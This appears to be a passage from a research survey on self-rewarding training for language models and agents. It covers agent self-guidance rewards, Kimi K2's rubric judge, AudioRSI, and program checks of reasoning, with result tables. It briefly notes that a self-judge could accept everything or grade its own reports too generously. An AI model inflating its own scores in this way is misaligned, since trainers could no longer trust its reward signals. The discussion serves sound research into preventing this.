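| Guidance, never used as a reward | 49.2% |
| Guidance used as a reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Guidance used as a reward from step 40 onwards | 53.2% |
| Guidance used as a reward from step 40, then phased out | 56.3% |

Using the agent's labels as a reward helped only after the agent had practised writing them, and using them from the start did more harm than good. Across three models and three benchmarks, the full method raised success rates by an average of 12.3 points compared with training without guidance. About two thirds of that gain, 8.2 points, came from writing guidance before acting, without any self-reward. The agent also writes guidance during the tests, so some of the gain comes from extra reasoning at test time.

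Wang and colleagues then tested whether the guidance had improved. They froze the policy after 40 training steps and gave it guidance from different stages of training. Its success rate was 18% with guidance from step 10, 25% from step 40 and 27% from step 80. This is good evidence that the agent became a more useful judge of its own progress. But the self-reward didn't start until step 40, so most of the increase in success came while the agent was learning from the environment alone.

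Wang and colleagues also tried to train the guidance in advance. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, saw whole episodes from a household task and scored a small model's step-by-step assessments. The small model got better at assessing the recorded episodes, but its guidance gave no lasting benefit in later reinforcement learning, and using it as a reward made training unstable. They attribute this to the difference between recorded episodes and those the changing policy produces. Training in advance also rewarded accurate labels, whereas online training rewards guidance that leads to success. An accurate label may not help the agent decide what to do next.

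Every version in these experiments receives the environment's reward, so the results support using self-guidance in addition to that reward. They don't show whether self-guidance would help without it.

### Tying the self-judge to checkable tasks

Developers of larger models have also combined self-judging with outside checks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, uses a rubric, or written list of criteria, to judge its own work on tasks that have no answer key, such as research reports. According to *Born To Be Agentic*, the reward for mathematics and programming comes only from known solutions or unit tests.

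According to a technical summary by Guo (2025), the model's judge scores open-ended work only after it has proved reliable on tasks with checkable answers. A judge that accepted everything would fail on those tasks, since it would approve programs that don't pass their tests. The checkable tasks serve the same purpose as the labelled examples in Soft-SVeRL, but here the checker can keep producing new labels as the model changes.

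The arrangement relies on judging skill carrying over from programs to prose. It may not, since the vision judge UnifiedReward-Think became much better at judging general images but not noticeably better at judging physical questions. A model could learn to judge code strictly and still score its own reports too generously. K2's benchmark scores don't show whether the skill carried over, because they reflect everything in its training.

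*AudioRSI* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, for a model that reasons about sound. Combining a check on the final answer with the model's critiques of its own answers worked better than using the check alone or combining it with a frozen judge. This suggests some value in a judge that changes with the solver, as long as an outside check remains. But the critiques require a lot of computation, with 56 for every eight answers, and the comparison doesn't show how well the check alone could do with the same computing time.

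### Programs that check the reasoning

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), Zhang uses programs instead of the model's own judgment to choose the training data. The model writes eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems, the programs decide which to keep, and the model trains to imitate those. The cycle then repeats.

A solution passes only if its final answer is right and at least 80% of the calculations the program can read are correct. For example, the program would reject a solution that reached the right answer of 45 if its only readable calculation was 9 × 5 = 50. It also checks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. About a third of solutions with right answers failed these checks in the first round.

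| Solutions kept for training | Outside information | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | None | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Those matching the majority answer | None | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Those with the right answer | Answer key | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| Those that also pass the checks | Answer key and programs | 84.2% | 91.0% |

The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, started at 80.5% accuracy. Filtering by agreement among its own answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and an answer key added only 0.7 more. The programmed checks added another 5.2 points, and only with that filter was accuracy still rising in the fifth round.

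Zhang's explanation is that the other filters let flawed reasoning into the training data, where it builds up from round to round. The results fit this, but answer length may also have played a part. Zhang cut answers off at 2,048 tokens in the tests, and reasoning models often write more than that. The untrained model scored 45.5% on MATH-500, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size with no reasoning training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit. The checks could strengthen that effect if longer solutions are more likely to fail them.

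With the checks, training on these simple problems also raised the MATH-500 score to 51.2%, compared with 48.0% for majority voting and 46.2% for the answer key alone. The gains were largest in algebra and number theory and smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where a program that recomputes arithmetic has less to check.
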